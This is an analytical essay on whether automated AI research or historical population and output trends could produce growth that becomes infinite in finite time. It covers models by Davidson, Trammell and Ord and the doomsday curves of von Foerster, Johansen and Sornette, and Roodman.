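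Even an accurate measurement of a fourfold gain would not show that φ is above 1. If AI makes research four times as fast and the gain stays constant, exponential growth continues at four times the old rate. For the growth rate to keep rising, each improvement in AI has to speed up research again by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The most useful evidence would therefore be measurements, across successive models, of how much each one sped up research and how much progress it produced.

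### Feedback through other kinds of research

AI researchers could also design better chips, and better chips could run more AI researchers. Suppose that A is the efficiency of software and H the quality of hardware, and that

dA/dt = k·A^0.5·H^0.6

dH/dt = k·H^0.5·A^0.6

If either one stays constant, the growth rate of the other falls, because its own exponent is only 0.5. But if both start at 1, they remain equal and each follows the power law with φ = 1.1, so they diverge together. If the exponents of 0.6 were 0.3 instead, the combined exponent would be 0.8 and neither would diverge.

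Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, develop this idea for a network of research sectors. The exponents for any number of sectors form a square table, or matrix, and the test is whether its largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. In this example, it is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The paper also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

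In their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. This is a type II explosion in the sense of Aghion, Jones and Jones. The result depends on the complete automation of software research, which current laboratories have not reached.

Economic feedback loops also take longer. A new algorithm can run on existing computers, but turning higher revenue into more computing power requires building chips and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues leave these loops out of their calibration partly for this reason. They note that investors, rather than revenue, have funded most of the laboratories' spending, so expectations of future progress can speed up research before the economy grows.

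### The experiment bottleneck

Researchers also need to test their ideas, and experiments on AI models use a lot of computing power. If computing power becomes the limiting factor, adding more AI researchers won't help much.

The argument comes from growth economics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a sceptical essay about the economy as a whole, quotes Aghion, Jones and Jones's view that growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. When AI automates most of a process, the remaining parts account for more of the cost and determine how fast the whole process improves. They argue that this can prevent explosive growth even if AI produces the ideas.

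Economists usually represent the problem with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. If E is the computing power for experiments, research effort is

R = (a·L^ρ + (1−a)·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

R then replaces L in the equation for dA/dt. The weight a measures the importance of labour at the start, and σ measures how easily labour can substitute for experiments. Dalgaard and Kreiner used the same kind of function for researchers and existing knowledge. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes L^a·E^(1−a), the form Davidson and Houlden assume.

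The table shows how research effort changes when labour increases and E stays constant. Labour, E and R all start at 1, and a is 1/2.

| σ | R with 10 times the labour | R with 900 times the labour | R with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 240 | no limit |

Davidson and Houlden's AI workforce has 30 copies of each researcher, each working 30 times as fast, so it provides 900 times the original labour. At σ = 0.5, that increase only doubles research effort.

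When σ is below 1 and E is constant, efficiency cannot diverge. Here, φ equals 1 + λ·s − β, where s is the percentage gain in R from 1% more labour. As labour becomes abundant, R approaches a ceiling and s falls towards zero, so φ approaches 1 − β, which is below 1.

Acceleration can end early for this reason. Davidson and Houlden's median values imply a β of 0.25, so with λ at 0.6, acceleration requires s to be above 0.42. If s starts at 0.5 and σ is 0.8, s falls below 0.42 before labour has quadrupled. If σ is 1, s stays at 0.5 and acceleration continues indefinitely. If σ is 2, s rises towards 1, which raises φ from 1.05 towards 1.35. A small change in σ can therefore determine whether there is a divergence, as a small change in returns did in Solow's example.

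The evidence on σ is thin. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings from that attempt as inconclusive.

Interviews provide some evidence that the bottleneck is mild. AI researchers interviewed for the forecasting project *AI 2027* estimated that their progress would be only 40% slower with a tenth of their computing power. But this estimate alone is consistent with either a high σ or a small initial role for experiments. Asking about a hundredth of the computing power would help distinguish the two, because progress should be 64% slower if σ is 1 and slower still if σ is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues propose a similar survey, in which managers would estimate their progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power,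 or both.

Eth and Davidson question whether the amount of useful experimentation would stay constant. Better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so the same computers could run more and more of them. If the number of experiments rises in proportion to A, as labour does, then R also rises in proportion to A, whatever the value of σ, and φ is again 1 + λ − β.

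This reply works if experiments can stay the same size while algorithms improve. Davidson and Houlden think the most important experiments use about as much computing power as training a leading model. Leading models have grown along with computing power, so laboratories have not been able to run more of these experiments. Software has kept improving anyway, which suggests that it does not need a growing number of them. But Davidson and Houlden accept that constant computing power would make returns worse, so they reduce r from 4 to 3.

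A more serious problem for the reply is that algorithms may reach their full value only on larger computers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Hans Gundlach and colleagues showed in 2025 that past algorithmic progress was much greater for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which a model's capability is min(A, T)·T, where T is its training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until the laboratory gets more computing power, so A could become infinite while AI systems stopped improving.

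AI may also be able to improve only some of the software. Suppose training uses two algorithms, each accounting for half of the computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if the computation needed for that one falls to zero, the total falls by half and overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". During a spurt, growth could accelerate just as it would on the way to a divergence.

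Davidson and colleagues are more optimistic, finding that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Their result depends on the speed of automation, so an estimate of σ for today's laboratories would not settle the question by itself.

### How many researchers can work at once?

Even with unlimited experiments, the power law assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. If λ is 0.6, multiplying the number of researchers by a million always makes progress about 4,000 times faster. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. In his example, a robot factory will not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hires, because they have to find, install and test their improvements, and some of these steps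 must be done in sequence.

In Trammell's model, people or AI systems can productively use only a limited amount of research labour at any moment. Better technology for dividing and coordinating work raises this limit. If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the standard result holds. A slower rise delays the explosion, and if the rise is slow enough, automation leads to faster exponential growth without a divergence.

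In the power law, a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 gave a φ of 1.1 when all the additional researchers were useful. With the same values, φ falls below 1 if each doubling of efficiency raises the number of researchers who can usefully work at once by less than about 78%. If that number never rises, φ is 0.5.

Nobody has measured this rate for AI research, and Trammell says people have barely studied it. Past growth rates are little help if, as he thinks, the shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint. AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. That could cause a large one-time increase in the maximum, but a single increase, however large, does not keep φ above 1.

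He proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. This would show the group size at which agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change it. A larger group can run more experiments at once, but it cannot make a single training run finish sooner, because many of the run's calculations depend on the results of earlier ones.

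## Can a process made of separate steps diverge?

An AI system can't help build its successor until its own training is over. The power law leaves out this wait, because in a differential equation every small gain immediately raises the rate of change. Ord includes the wait in his August 2026 Forethought study and finds that divergence is much harder to achieve.

All real feedback takes time. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound has to travel back to the microphone before it can get louder, so the volume rises in steps. In Ord's example, they are 30 metres apart, so each step lasts about a tenth of a second. A continuous equation is good enough for steps this short. But a round of AI research can last months or years, and the question of divergence concerns what happens after infinitely many rounds.

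### Why large gains are not enough

Let Aₙ be the level of capability after n rounds of the feedback loop, and let f(A) be the gain from a round that starts at level A. Then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Suppose every round takes one year. Only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on that date, however fast f grows.

With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The number of digits roughly doubles each year, which is double exponential growth. The differential equation dA/dt = A² becomes infinite at the end of the first year, when the stepwise process has only reached 2. Capability stays finite after every round even with f(A) = e^A, where three rounds raise it from 1 to about 3 × 10^19 and the fourth produces a number with more than 10^19 digits.

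Forethought's study explains the difference by comparing it to compound interest. At 100% interest a year, one dollar becomes $2 if the bank adds interest once, $2.61 if it does so monthly, and $2.72 if it does so continuously. How often growth compounds matters much more when growth is hyperbolic. Suppose capability, A, starts at 1, and we split the year into equal rounds that each add A² divided by the number of rounds. Capability then ends the year at 2 with one round, 2.6 with two, and 6.9 with twelve, and it becomes infinite only if compounding is continuous.

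Differential equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but never diverges only in a very narrow range of cases. With a fixed generation time, such growth occurs whenever doubling the level A more than doubles the gain, by a margin that keeps widening as A rises, as when the gain is proportional to any power of A above 1.

### Ord's theorem

The generation time need not stay fixed, since better AI systems may finish each round sooner. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round. The theorem in the Forethought study says that capability becomes infinite in finite time exactly when two conditions hold:

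- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum.
- The gains in capability have an infinite sum.

Ord calls the first condition the Zeno condition, because Zeno's paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. He calls the second the boundlessness condition.

Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds end before any given date, and finitely many finite gains leave capability finite. If the gains have a finite sum, capability can never exceed the starting level plus that sum. The two conditions together are also sufficient. If both hold, then for any finite level, some round takes capability above it, because the gains have an infinite sum. That round ends before the date reached by adding all the generation times to the start date, because later rounds also take time. Capability therefore passes every finite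 level before that date.

The simplest example has generation times of 2 years, 1 year, 1/2 year and so on, as in Ord's version of Solomonoff's model. These times add up to 4 years, so infinitely many generations fit into 4 years. Even if the gains don't grow and each generation adds just 1, capability becomes infinite at the end of year 4, although one second earlier it has risen by only 26.

Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. About 12,400 rounds fit into the first ten years and about 10^43 into the first hundred. Forethought's study combines these times with a rule that multiplies capability, A, by 2^A in each round. Starting from 1, capability reaches 2, 8 and 2,048, and then a number with 620 digits shortly after year 2. It still never diverges, because only a finite number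 of rounds have finished by any date.

The opposite process has almost the same generation times, 1/n^1.01 years, and its nth round adds only 1/n to capability. The times sum to about 100.6 years and the gains sum to infinity, so capability diverges in year 101. One second before it diverges, capability has risen by only about 2,190. The process that never diverges passed this level nearly a century earlier.

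The border for the generation times resembles the one for f in the blow-up condition, because the sum of 1/f(n) over whole numbers and the integral of 1/f(x) are both finite or both infinite, provided that f keeps rising. Generation times of 1/(n·log n) add up to an infinite total, while times of 1/(n·(log n)²) add up to a finite one. According to Forethought, Moravec found much the same border for computers that design faster computers. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, and generation times shorten in proportion, all the generations together take 1.64 times as long as the first, but if it is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite.

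A capability curve can become steeper because each round achieves more or because each round takes less time. The continuous equation does not distinguish between these, but only shorter rounds can produce a divergence, so it matters how a laboratory uses additional AI researchers. If the researchers work on a more ambitious successor over the same six months, the gain per round rises but the rounds do not get shorter.

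### Doubling time and generation time

People usually describe fast growth by its doubling time, which combines the length of a round with its gain:

doubling time = Tₙ / log₂(Aₙ/Aₙ₋₁)

If one loop doubles capability every month and another quadruples it every two months, both have a doubling time of one month. The doubling time can therefore fall to zero while the generation time stays constant.

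Suppose every round takes a year, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. These rounds contain one, two, four and eight doublings, so the doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and then 1.5. Capability still doesn't diverge, because each round takes a full year. If it starts at 1, after ten years it is a number with 308 digits, which is finite. A forecaster who assumed that only one doubling happened at each speed would wrongly predict a divergence after 24 months, the sum of 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on.

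### Equations with a fixed delay

One might suspect that this result comes from treating progress as a series of jumps. Forethought's study shows that smooth growth behaves in the same way if feedback takes time. In a delayed differential equation, today's rate of change depends on the level a time T ago:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

Suppose f(A) = 0.02·A², the delay is ten years, and A was 1 until year 0. During the first ten years, the rate depends only on the old level of 1, so A rises by 0.02 a year and reaches 1.2. The levels during those ten years determine the rate for the next ten, by the end of which A reaches 1.44. The same calculation works for every later ten-year period. Each period starts with finite levels and adds a finite amount, so A cannot diverge in any of them. In year 50, when the equation without the delay diverges, A is only about 3.1.

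The level can diverge, but only if the delay shrinks toward zero quickly enough as the divergence date approaches. Ord prefers the stepwise model because it keeps the separate rounds and is easier to work with.

### A floor on the generation time

Suppose each round doubles capability, the first round takes 300 months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The lengths of the rounds add up to 600 months, so capability diverges at month 600. This is the first section's φ = 2 example, divided into rounds. At the end of each round, capability lies exactly on the curve 50/(50 − t), with t in years.

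If no round can take less than a month, the first nine rounds are unaffected, since the ninth takes 1.17 months. They end at month 598.8, when capability has risen 512-fold. The tenth would have taken 0.59 months but now takes a full month, as does every round after it. Capability then doubles every month, which is exponential growth. At month 600, it is 1,024 times its starting level.

Any floor prevents divergence, but what happens before and afterwards depends greatly on its length.

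| Shortest possible round | Rise in capability before the floor takes effect | Capability one year after month 600 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 32-fold | 128 |
| One month | 512-fold | 4.2 million |
| One day | 16,384-fold | a number with 115 digits |
| One second | 1.1 billion-fold | a number with 9.5 million digits |

If each step took at least one second, the divergent equation would be accurate over a billionfold rise in capability, so its eventual failure would be little reassurance. If the minimum were one year, the equation would fail early and predict far too much growth.

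Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. He says existing feedback loops take anywhere from seconds to decades. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips, takes decades. Designing better pretraining, the main stage of training an AI model, takes months. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that surrounds the model, in seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold without changing the underlying model will probably run out of improvements, so its gains would have a finite sum even though its rounds may be short enough for the theorem.

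A floor can also arise because AI speeds up some parts of a round more than others. Suppose a round consists of two months of research and one month of training. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the round takes 1.2 months, and if it makes it a hundred times faster, 1.02 months. To get below a month, the laboratory has to shorten the training itself. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that do this by making their successors faster to train. As Forethought's study notes, they don't suggest that these improvements could continue indefinitely.

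### Ord's phases of an intelligence explosion

If generations have a minimum length and capability has a maximum, an intelligence explosion passes through several phases. In Ord's phase 0, people do all the research and capability grows exponentially. In phase 1, AI does more and more of the work and generations get shorter, so the growth rate rises. This is the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential. Phase 2 begins when generations are about as short as they can be, and capability then grows exponentially again, at a much higher rate. In phase 3, growth slows as capability approaches its maximum, making the overall curve S-shaped.

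A divergent equation might fit the data well during phase 1, for instance if each round were 10% shorter than the last. If the first round took a year, the equation would diverge after ten years. But if no round could take less than a month, phase 1 would end after 24 rounds, which would take a little over nine years. The equation would probably stop fitting even earlier, because Ord expects the growth rate to rise more slowly towards the end of the phase.

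There are some signs that phase 1 has begun. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, quotes a METR study that found Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. But the essay also mentions critics who attribute the gains to spending on computing power, which has grown even faster. We also can't tell from the doubled rate whether rounds have become shorter or each one achieves more.

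The exponential growth in phase 2 depends on Ord's assumption that each round multiplies capability by the same factor, which he finds plausible but does not establish. If the gain rose with the square of capability, as in the earlier example, monthly rounds would take capability from 1 to more than 3 million in five months. A minimum generation time rules out divergence, but it does not by itself prevent faster-than-exponential growth.

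Ord does not find the absence of a divergence reassuring. Even if automation only made AI research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as humans would make in a decade.

### Do overlapping loops have a single generation time?

A short search found no published reply to Ord's argument, so the objections below, and the answers to them, are the present author's own.

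In the theorem, each round starts when the previous one ends, but in real research the rounds overlap. Suppose twelve teams each take a year to build a new system and start a month apart. A new system then appears every month, but an improvement in one system still takes a year to reach the next system it helps to build. Adding teams can make the interval between releases as short as one likes without changing this generation time, so frequent releases are poor evidence that the loop has become faster.

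Different loops also run at different speeds. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delay, which is the time it takes to train a new model. Chip production has the longest, because companies have to build new factories. A single average for all three would be misleading, because the delay in one loop might shrink towards zero while another loop still took ten years.

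Ord's conclusion doesn't require a single number. If every loop takes at least a month, then progress over the next month depends only on levels that AI systems and chips have already reached. The argument for delayed equations then applies one month at a time, however many loops there are and however they overlap. Progress can diverge only if at least one path through the loops becomes arbitrarily short.

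Even that may not be enough. Suppose software can improve at most tenfold on any generation of chips before it needs better ones, and each new generation of chips takes at least two years. Rounds of software improvement might then shrink to almost no time, but their combined gain could not exceed tenfold until the next chips arrived. Gains from new chips have no such limit, but the chips arrive too slowly. The combined process does not diverge in finite time, because only finitely many generations of chips arrive before any date and each allows only a finite improvement in software.

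### Do steps or delays prevent divergence?

Much of AI research consists of small improvements, some of which researchers can use immediately. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* models progress as separate improvements that arrive at random times. The level can still diverge, because a larger AI workforce finds the next improvement sooner. If the average wait for the nth improvement is 1/n² years, infinitely many arrive within 1.64 years on average. This agrees with Ord's theorem, since the waits approach zero quickly enough.

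If each improvement takes a month to come into use, the process can no longer diverge, because the pace of discovery over the next month depends only on improvements already in use, and only finitely many new ones can arrive in that time. The delayed equation never diverges even though it has no steps, and the random process can diverge in separate steps because it has no delay. A minimum delay in the feedback is therefore what prevents divergence, and separate steps matter only because they usually involve such a delay.

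Ord's case therefore depends on the empirical claim that improvements which take effect almost immediately cannot sustain growth by themselves. His scaffold example makes this claim plausible but does not establish it. A laboratory might also replace one large training run with many small updates to the same model. If the updates together achieved as much as the large run, the laboratory would have an incentive to keep shortening its rounds, because its gains would compound more often.

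### How good is the continuous approximation?

Before the floor takes effect, a continuous equation can approximate a stepwise process very accurately. Suppose each round raises capability by a fixed percentage, the length of a round is inversely proportional to capability, and capability initially rises by 1/300 of its level a month. The continuous equation with this initial pace and φ = 2 diverges at month 300. The stepwise process diverges later by exactly the length of its first round. If each round doubles capability and the first takes 300 months, it diverges at month 600. If each round adds 10% and the first takes 30 months, it diverges at month 330, and if each round adds 1% and the first takes 3 months, it diverges at month 303.

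Shorter rounds therefore make the continuous equation more accurate, but they also leave less room for acceleration if rounds have a minimum length. If that minimum is one month, rounds that start at 30 months can shrink by a factor of at most 30, and rounds that start at 3 months by a factor of at most three. If the percentage gain per round stays the same, the growth rate can rise by no more than this factor. A laboratory that cut its generation time from a year to a month would raise its growth rate twelvefold, and any further acceleration would have to come from larger gains per round. Outsiders would need to know how long rounds take now and how far companies could shorten them to estimate how much acceleration is possible. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and the later stage in which models practise on tasks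 with checkable answers.

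## Do population and output records point to a date?

Any feedback loop between AI systems and AI research is at most a few years old, but the loop between people and ideas is as old as humanity. If the older loop has made growth hyperbolic, long records of population and output should show it. Since 1960, several researchers have fitted such records with curves that become infinite in finite time, and most have calculated the date when that would happen.

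### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Fruit flies in a bottle stop multiplying once they have to compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that a larger human population would grow faster. They let the growth rate rise as a power of the population, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The result was

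N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In terms of the power law, φ is 1 + 1/0.99, or about 2.01, so population grows almost exactly as its own square. The 0.87 puts the divergence on 13 November.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* gives different constants for the 1960 formula, with an exponent of exactly 1 and a numerator of 2.15 × 10^5, apparently in millions of people. That version implies 3.2 billion people in 1958, while the original formula implies 2.7 billion.

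The date has passed. The table compares the original formula with population milestones from Johansen and Sornette and with the current figure of about 8.3 billion from the Slovenian news report *'Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026'*.

| Year | Estimated population | Population from the formula | Yearly growth rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 300 million | 95 million | 0.05% |
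| 1804 | 1 billion | 0.85 billion | 0.4% |
| 1927 | 2 billion | 1.9 billion | 1.0% |
| 1960 | 3 billion | 2.8 billion | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 4 billion | 3.6 billion | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 5 billion | 4.7 billion | 2.5% |
| 1999 | 6 billion | 6.8 billion | 3.6% |
| mid-2026 | 8.3 billion | 480 billion | 268% |

World population was higher than the formula predicted for three decades after 1960. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, but IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says it began to fall behind around 1993. The formula predicted today's population for 2004, and its prediction for the middle of 2026 is almost 60 times too high.

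Von Foerster and his colleagues gave the date a margin of error of plus or minus 5.5 years, but this does not account for the miss. If we move the divergence to 2032 and change nothing else, the formula still gives 33 billion people for November 2026. The margin measures how precisely the data fix the date if the equation is right, and does not cover the possibility that the equation stops holding.

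### Why population left the curve

The equation stopped matching population growth soon after 1960. It sets the growth rate at 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the predicted date, so the rate should have reached 3% in 1994 and 10% in 2017. The real rate never got much above 2%. Johansen and Sornette date the peak in growth to 1970. According to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts it in the early 1960s and thinks the model was accurate only until demographic conditions changed.

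The main reason is that people have fewer children. IBTimes UK reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended such a drop. They calculated that halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family, would hold the population steady, and they mentioned proposals such as heavy taxes on larger families. Population is still rising, partly because people live longer. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reports a UN forecast that it will peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

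Von Foerster's curve is hyperbolic, not exponential as UA.News calls it. An exponential would have predicted today's population fairly well. A population of 3 billion in 1960 that kept growing at 1.5% a year, the formula's rate for that year, would be about 8.1 billion today. The match is partly luck, because real growth was faster at first and then slower.

### Kremer's model of people and ideas

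Why would population have grown as its own square for so long? The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in 1993. In Sandberg's summary, the model has two equations:

Y = Y0·(A·L)^(1−α)

dA/dt = B·L·A

L is the population, A is knowledge and Y is output, which we can think of as food. The exponent 1 − α is below 1 because land is limited, so twice as many people cannot grow twice as much food. In the second equation, twice as many people have twice as many ideas, and each idea raises knowledge by a fixed percentage.

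Kremer then assumes that population always rises to the level that the food supply can support. Output per person therefore stays at a subsistence level, ȳ. Setting Y equal to ȳ·L in the first equation gives

L^α = (Y0/ȳ)·A^(1−α)

so population is proportional to A^((1−α)/α), and its growth rate is (1−α)/α times the growth rate of knowledge. The growth rate of knowledge is B·L, which gives

dL/dt = [B·(1−α)/α]·L²

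This is the power law with φ = 2. For example, if α is 1/2, doubling knowledge doubles the number of people the land can feed. Twice as many people have ideas twice as fast, so the population's growth rate also doubles.

Knowledge in the model still diverges if ideas get harder to find, as long as they don't get harder too quickly. Suppose the returns exponent for knowledge is φ, instead of 1, when population is fixed. When population responds to food, the exponent becomes φ + (1−α)/α, and knowledge diverges if this sum exceeds 1. If α is 1/2, any φ above zero is enough, and the rough estimate of 0.8 for computer chips is well above that. The estimate of −1.7 for the whole US economy meets the condition only if α is below about 0.27.

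Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. He found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population size, as the model predicts. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds a similar pattern in estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, in which the growth rates of both population and output rise roughly in line with their levels.

The model also shows why the pattern ended. Once people became richer and had fewer children, more food no longer led to more people, and population could no longer keep pace with knowledge. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this change can explain both the acceleration of the last ten thousand years and the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies over the last 150. If he is right, any date found by extending the old curve depends on a feedback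 loop that no longer operates.

### Johansen and Sornette's 2052

Johansen and Sornette fitted divergent curves to UN population figures for the years 0 to 1998, to DeLong's estimates of world output, and to stock indices such as the Dow Jones, which they took back to 1790. Their simplest curve for population is

N = A + B·(t* − t)^z

With z at −1.9 and A close to zero, it diverges in 2078, half a century after von Foerster's date. This corresponds to a φ of about 1.5 in the power law.

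The early part of the two-thousand-year record has little effect on this date. With Johansen and Sornette's published constants, the curve gives a population of about 11 million for the year 0, although they put the real figure at about 300 million. They fitted the curve by minimising the error in the number of people, so a miss of 290 million in antiquity counts no more than an error of 5% today.

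Johansen and Sornette thought the date was still too uncertain, so they added oscillations to the curve that become shorter as t* approaches. The best fit then diverges in 2056 and the second best in 2079. To test how much the date depends on individual data points, they repeated the fit after removing up to three points from the beginning or the end. They summarise the results as 2052 ± 10, though the fit to data ending in 1970 disagreed with the others. The ten-year range therefore measures how much the date shifts when a few points are added to or dropped from one data set. The curve also has seven adjustable constants, which is a lot for a short series.

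Their fit to the Dow Jones diverges in 2053, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. They accepted only fits whose constants fell within ranges they had chosen partly from earlier stock market crashes, and this ruled out most of the candidates. The accepted curve predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, but the index did not close above 40,000 until May 2024.

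The predicted date is still ahead, but population growth has been slowing for more than half a century. Johansen and Sornette say that friction and finite size smooth out every real singularity, and they take the slowdown as a sign that the change of regime has begun. They may be right, but this reading makes the theory hard to test, because they could also have cited continued acceleration as support.

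### Cities that must innovate ever faster

In 2007, Luís Bettencourt and colleagues found a different kind of divergence in data on cities. Sandberg reports that measures of wealth and innovation rise with a city's population X as X^β, with β above 1, so larger cities produce more per person. A city spends some of its resources on maintenance, at a cost of R per inhabitant, and the rest on growth, at a cost of E for each new inhabitant. This gives

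dX/dt = (Y0/E)·X^β − (R/E)·X

where Y0 sets the level of resources. If β is above 1 and the city produces more than it needs for maintenance, X becomes infinite in finite time.

Bettencourt and colleagues don't think any city gets that far. It runs short of resources first, then shrinks and collapses unless an innovation removes the limit. The innovation starts a new cycle of growth, but the city is now larger, so it has less time before the next crisis. This time is proportional to 1/X^(β−1), where X is the city's size at the start of the cycle.

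If β is 1.2 and the city doubles in each cycle, each cycle is 13% shorter than the one before. If the first takes 50 years, infinitely many cycles fit into 386 years, so the city can avoid collapse only if the pace of innovation becomes infinite. The equation relates successive cycles and gives no calendar date. It also depends on comparisons between cities of different sizes, and a single city may gain less from doubling than those comparisons suggest.

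### Roodman's 2047

The most careful statistical treatment is by Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Earlier researchers mostly drew a curve through the data and treated the differences as errors. Roodman includes random shocks in the growth process itself. If an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, everything after it comes later too. Informally, his equation is

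growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shock

where y is gross world product, the total output of the world economy, and δ covers depreciation and other steady influences. B is φ − 1, so without the shocks and δ, any B above zero leads to divergence.

Using estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, Roodman finds a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which puts φ at about 1.55. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median date of divergence is 2047, and the probability that output never diverges is about 10^−69. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports a result that doesn't involve infinity: a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

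That tiny probability holds only if the model is right, and the model fits recent growth badly. Without shocks, an economy with B = 0.55 that diverges in 2047 should have been growing by 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.6% a year. If we start from this slower growth and keep the same B, the divergence moves to about 2069. The median of 2047 therefore requires growth to return quickly to its long-run relationship with the level of output.

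Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. He suggests that it may still increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or that growth may destroy something it depends on. In an earlier abstract of the paper, he says that the infinities disappear when the model also lets the economy affect its stock of natural resources, and that an explosion can then lead to an implosion.

Roodman also thinks steady growth is the greater puzzle. US output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and economists such as Jones attribute steady growth to a growing population. But US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without an obvious effect on that trend. He therefore thinks two centuries of steady growth could be a temporary departure from acceleration, or the start of a lasting slowdown.

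### Growth in exponential steps

Hanson (2000) models much the same history as a series of exponential stages. In the version Sandberg describes, world output doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. The growth rate was roughly constant within each stage, and the transitions between stages were fast. This model fitted the data better than a hyperbola.

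Each stage was 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Another jump of the same size would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days. If each stage also lasts for about the same number of doublings, Hanson's next stage should begin this century.

No finite number of exponential stages can produce a divergence, but an endless series could. If every stage were 140 times as fast as the last and contained the same number of doublings, all later stages combined would last less than 1% as long as the present one. A commenter in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an online debate about an article by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, makes this point to argue against treating the two readings as opposites. But the argument extends a pattern of only two jumps to infinitely many.

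### Kapitza's curve without a singularity

The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza accepted that population had grown at a rate proportional to its square, but he changed the model so that population never becomes infinite. According to Sandberg, he did this because human reproduction takes time, so the number of births cannot rise without limit. In the modified model, population grows fastest around the year 2000.

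A small change to the hyperbola has this effect. If N = C/(t* − t), the world gains C/(t* − t)² people a year, and this number becomes infinite at t*. Adding a constant to the denominator keeps it finite:

dN/dt = C / ((t* − t)² + T²)

where T is a few decades. Let C be 1.79 × 10^11, as in the 1960 formula, and let t* be 2000. With T at 45 years, the population is 6.2 billion in 2000 and 8.3 billion in 2026, and it never exceeds 12.5 billion. The match with today's population is no great achievement, because this value of T was chosen with hindsight.

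What the example does show is how late the difference appears. The same curve follows from an equation that depends only on the size of the population:

dN/dt = (C/T²)·sin²(N·T/C), with the angle in radians

For small N, this is almost the same as N²/C, the equation that diverges. Even at a population of 1 billion, which the world reached in 1804, the two growth rates differ by only 2%. So even perfect records from before 1800 would hardly have helped anyone tell whether population was heading for infinity or for 12.5 billion.

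### How good are the ancient figures?

Scholars have only rough historical estimates for most places and periods, although ancient China and Rome held censuses, as the funding organisation Open Philanthropy notes in its account of Roodman's work. Johansen and Sornette concede that all the population figures for past centuries come from some kind of statistical regression. If researchers fill the gaps with smooth curves, we should expect a smooth curve to fit the data well.

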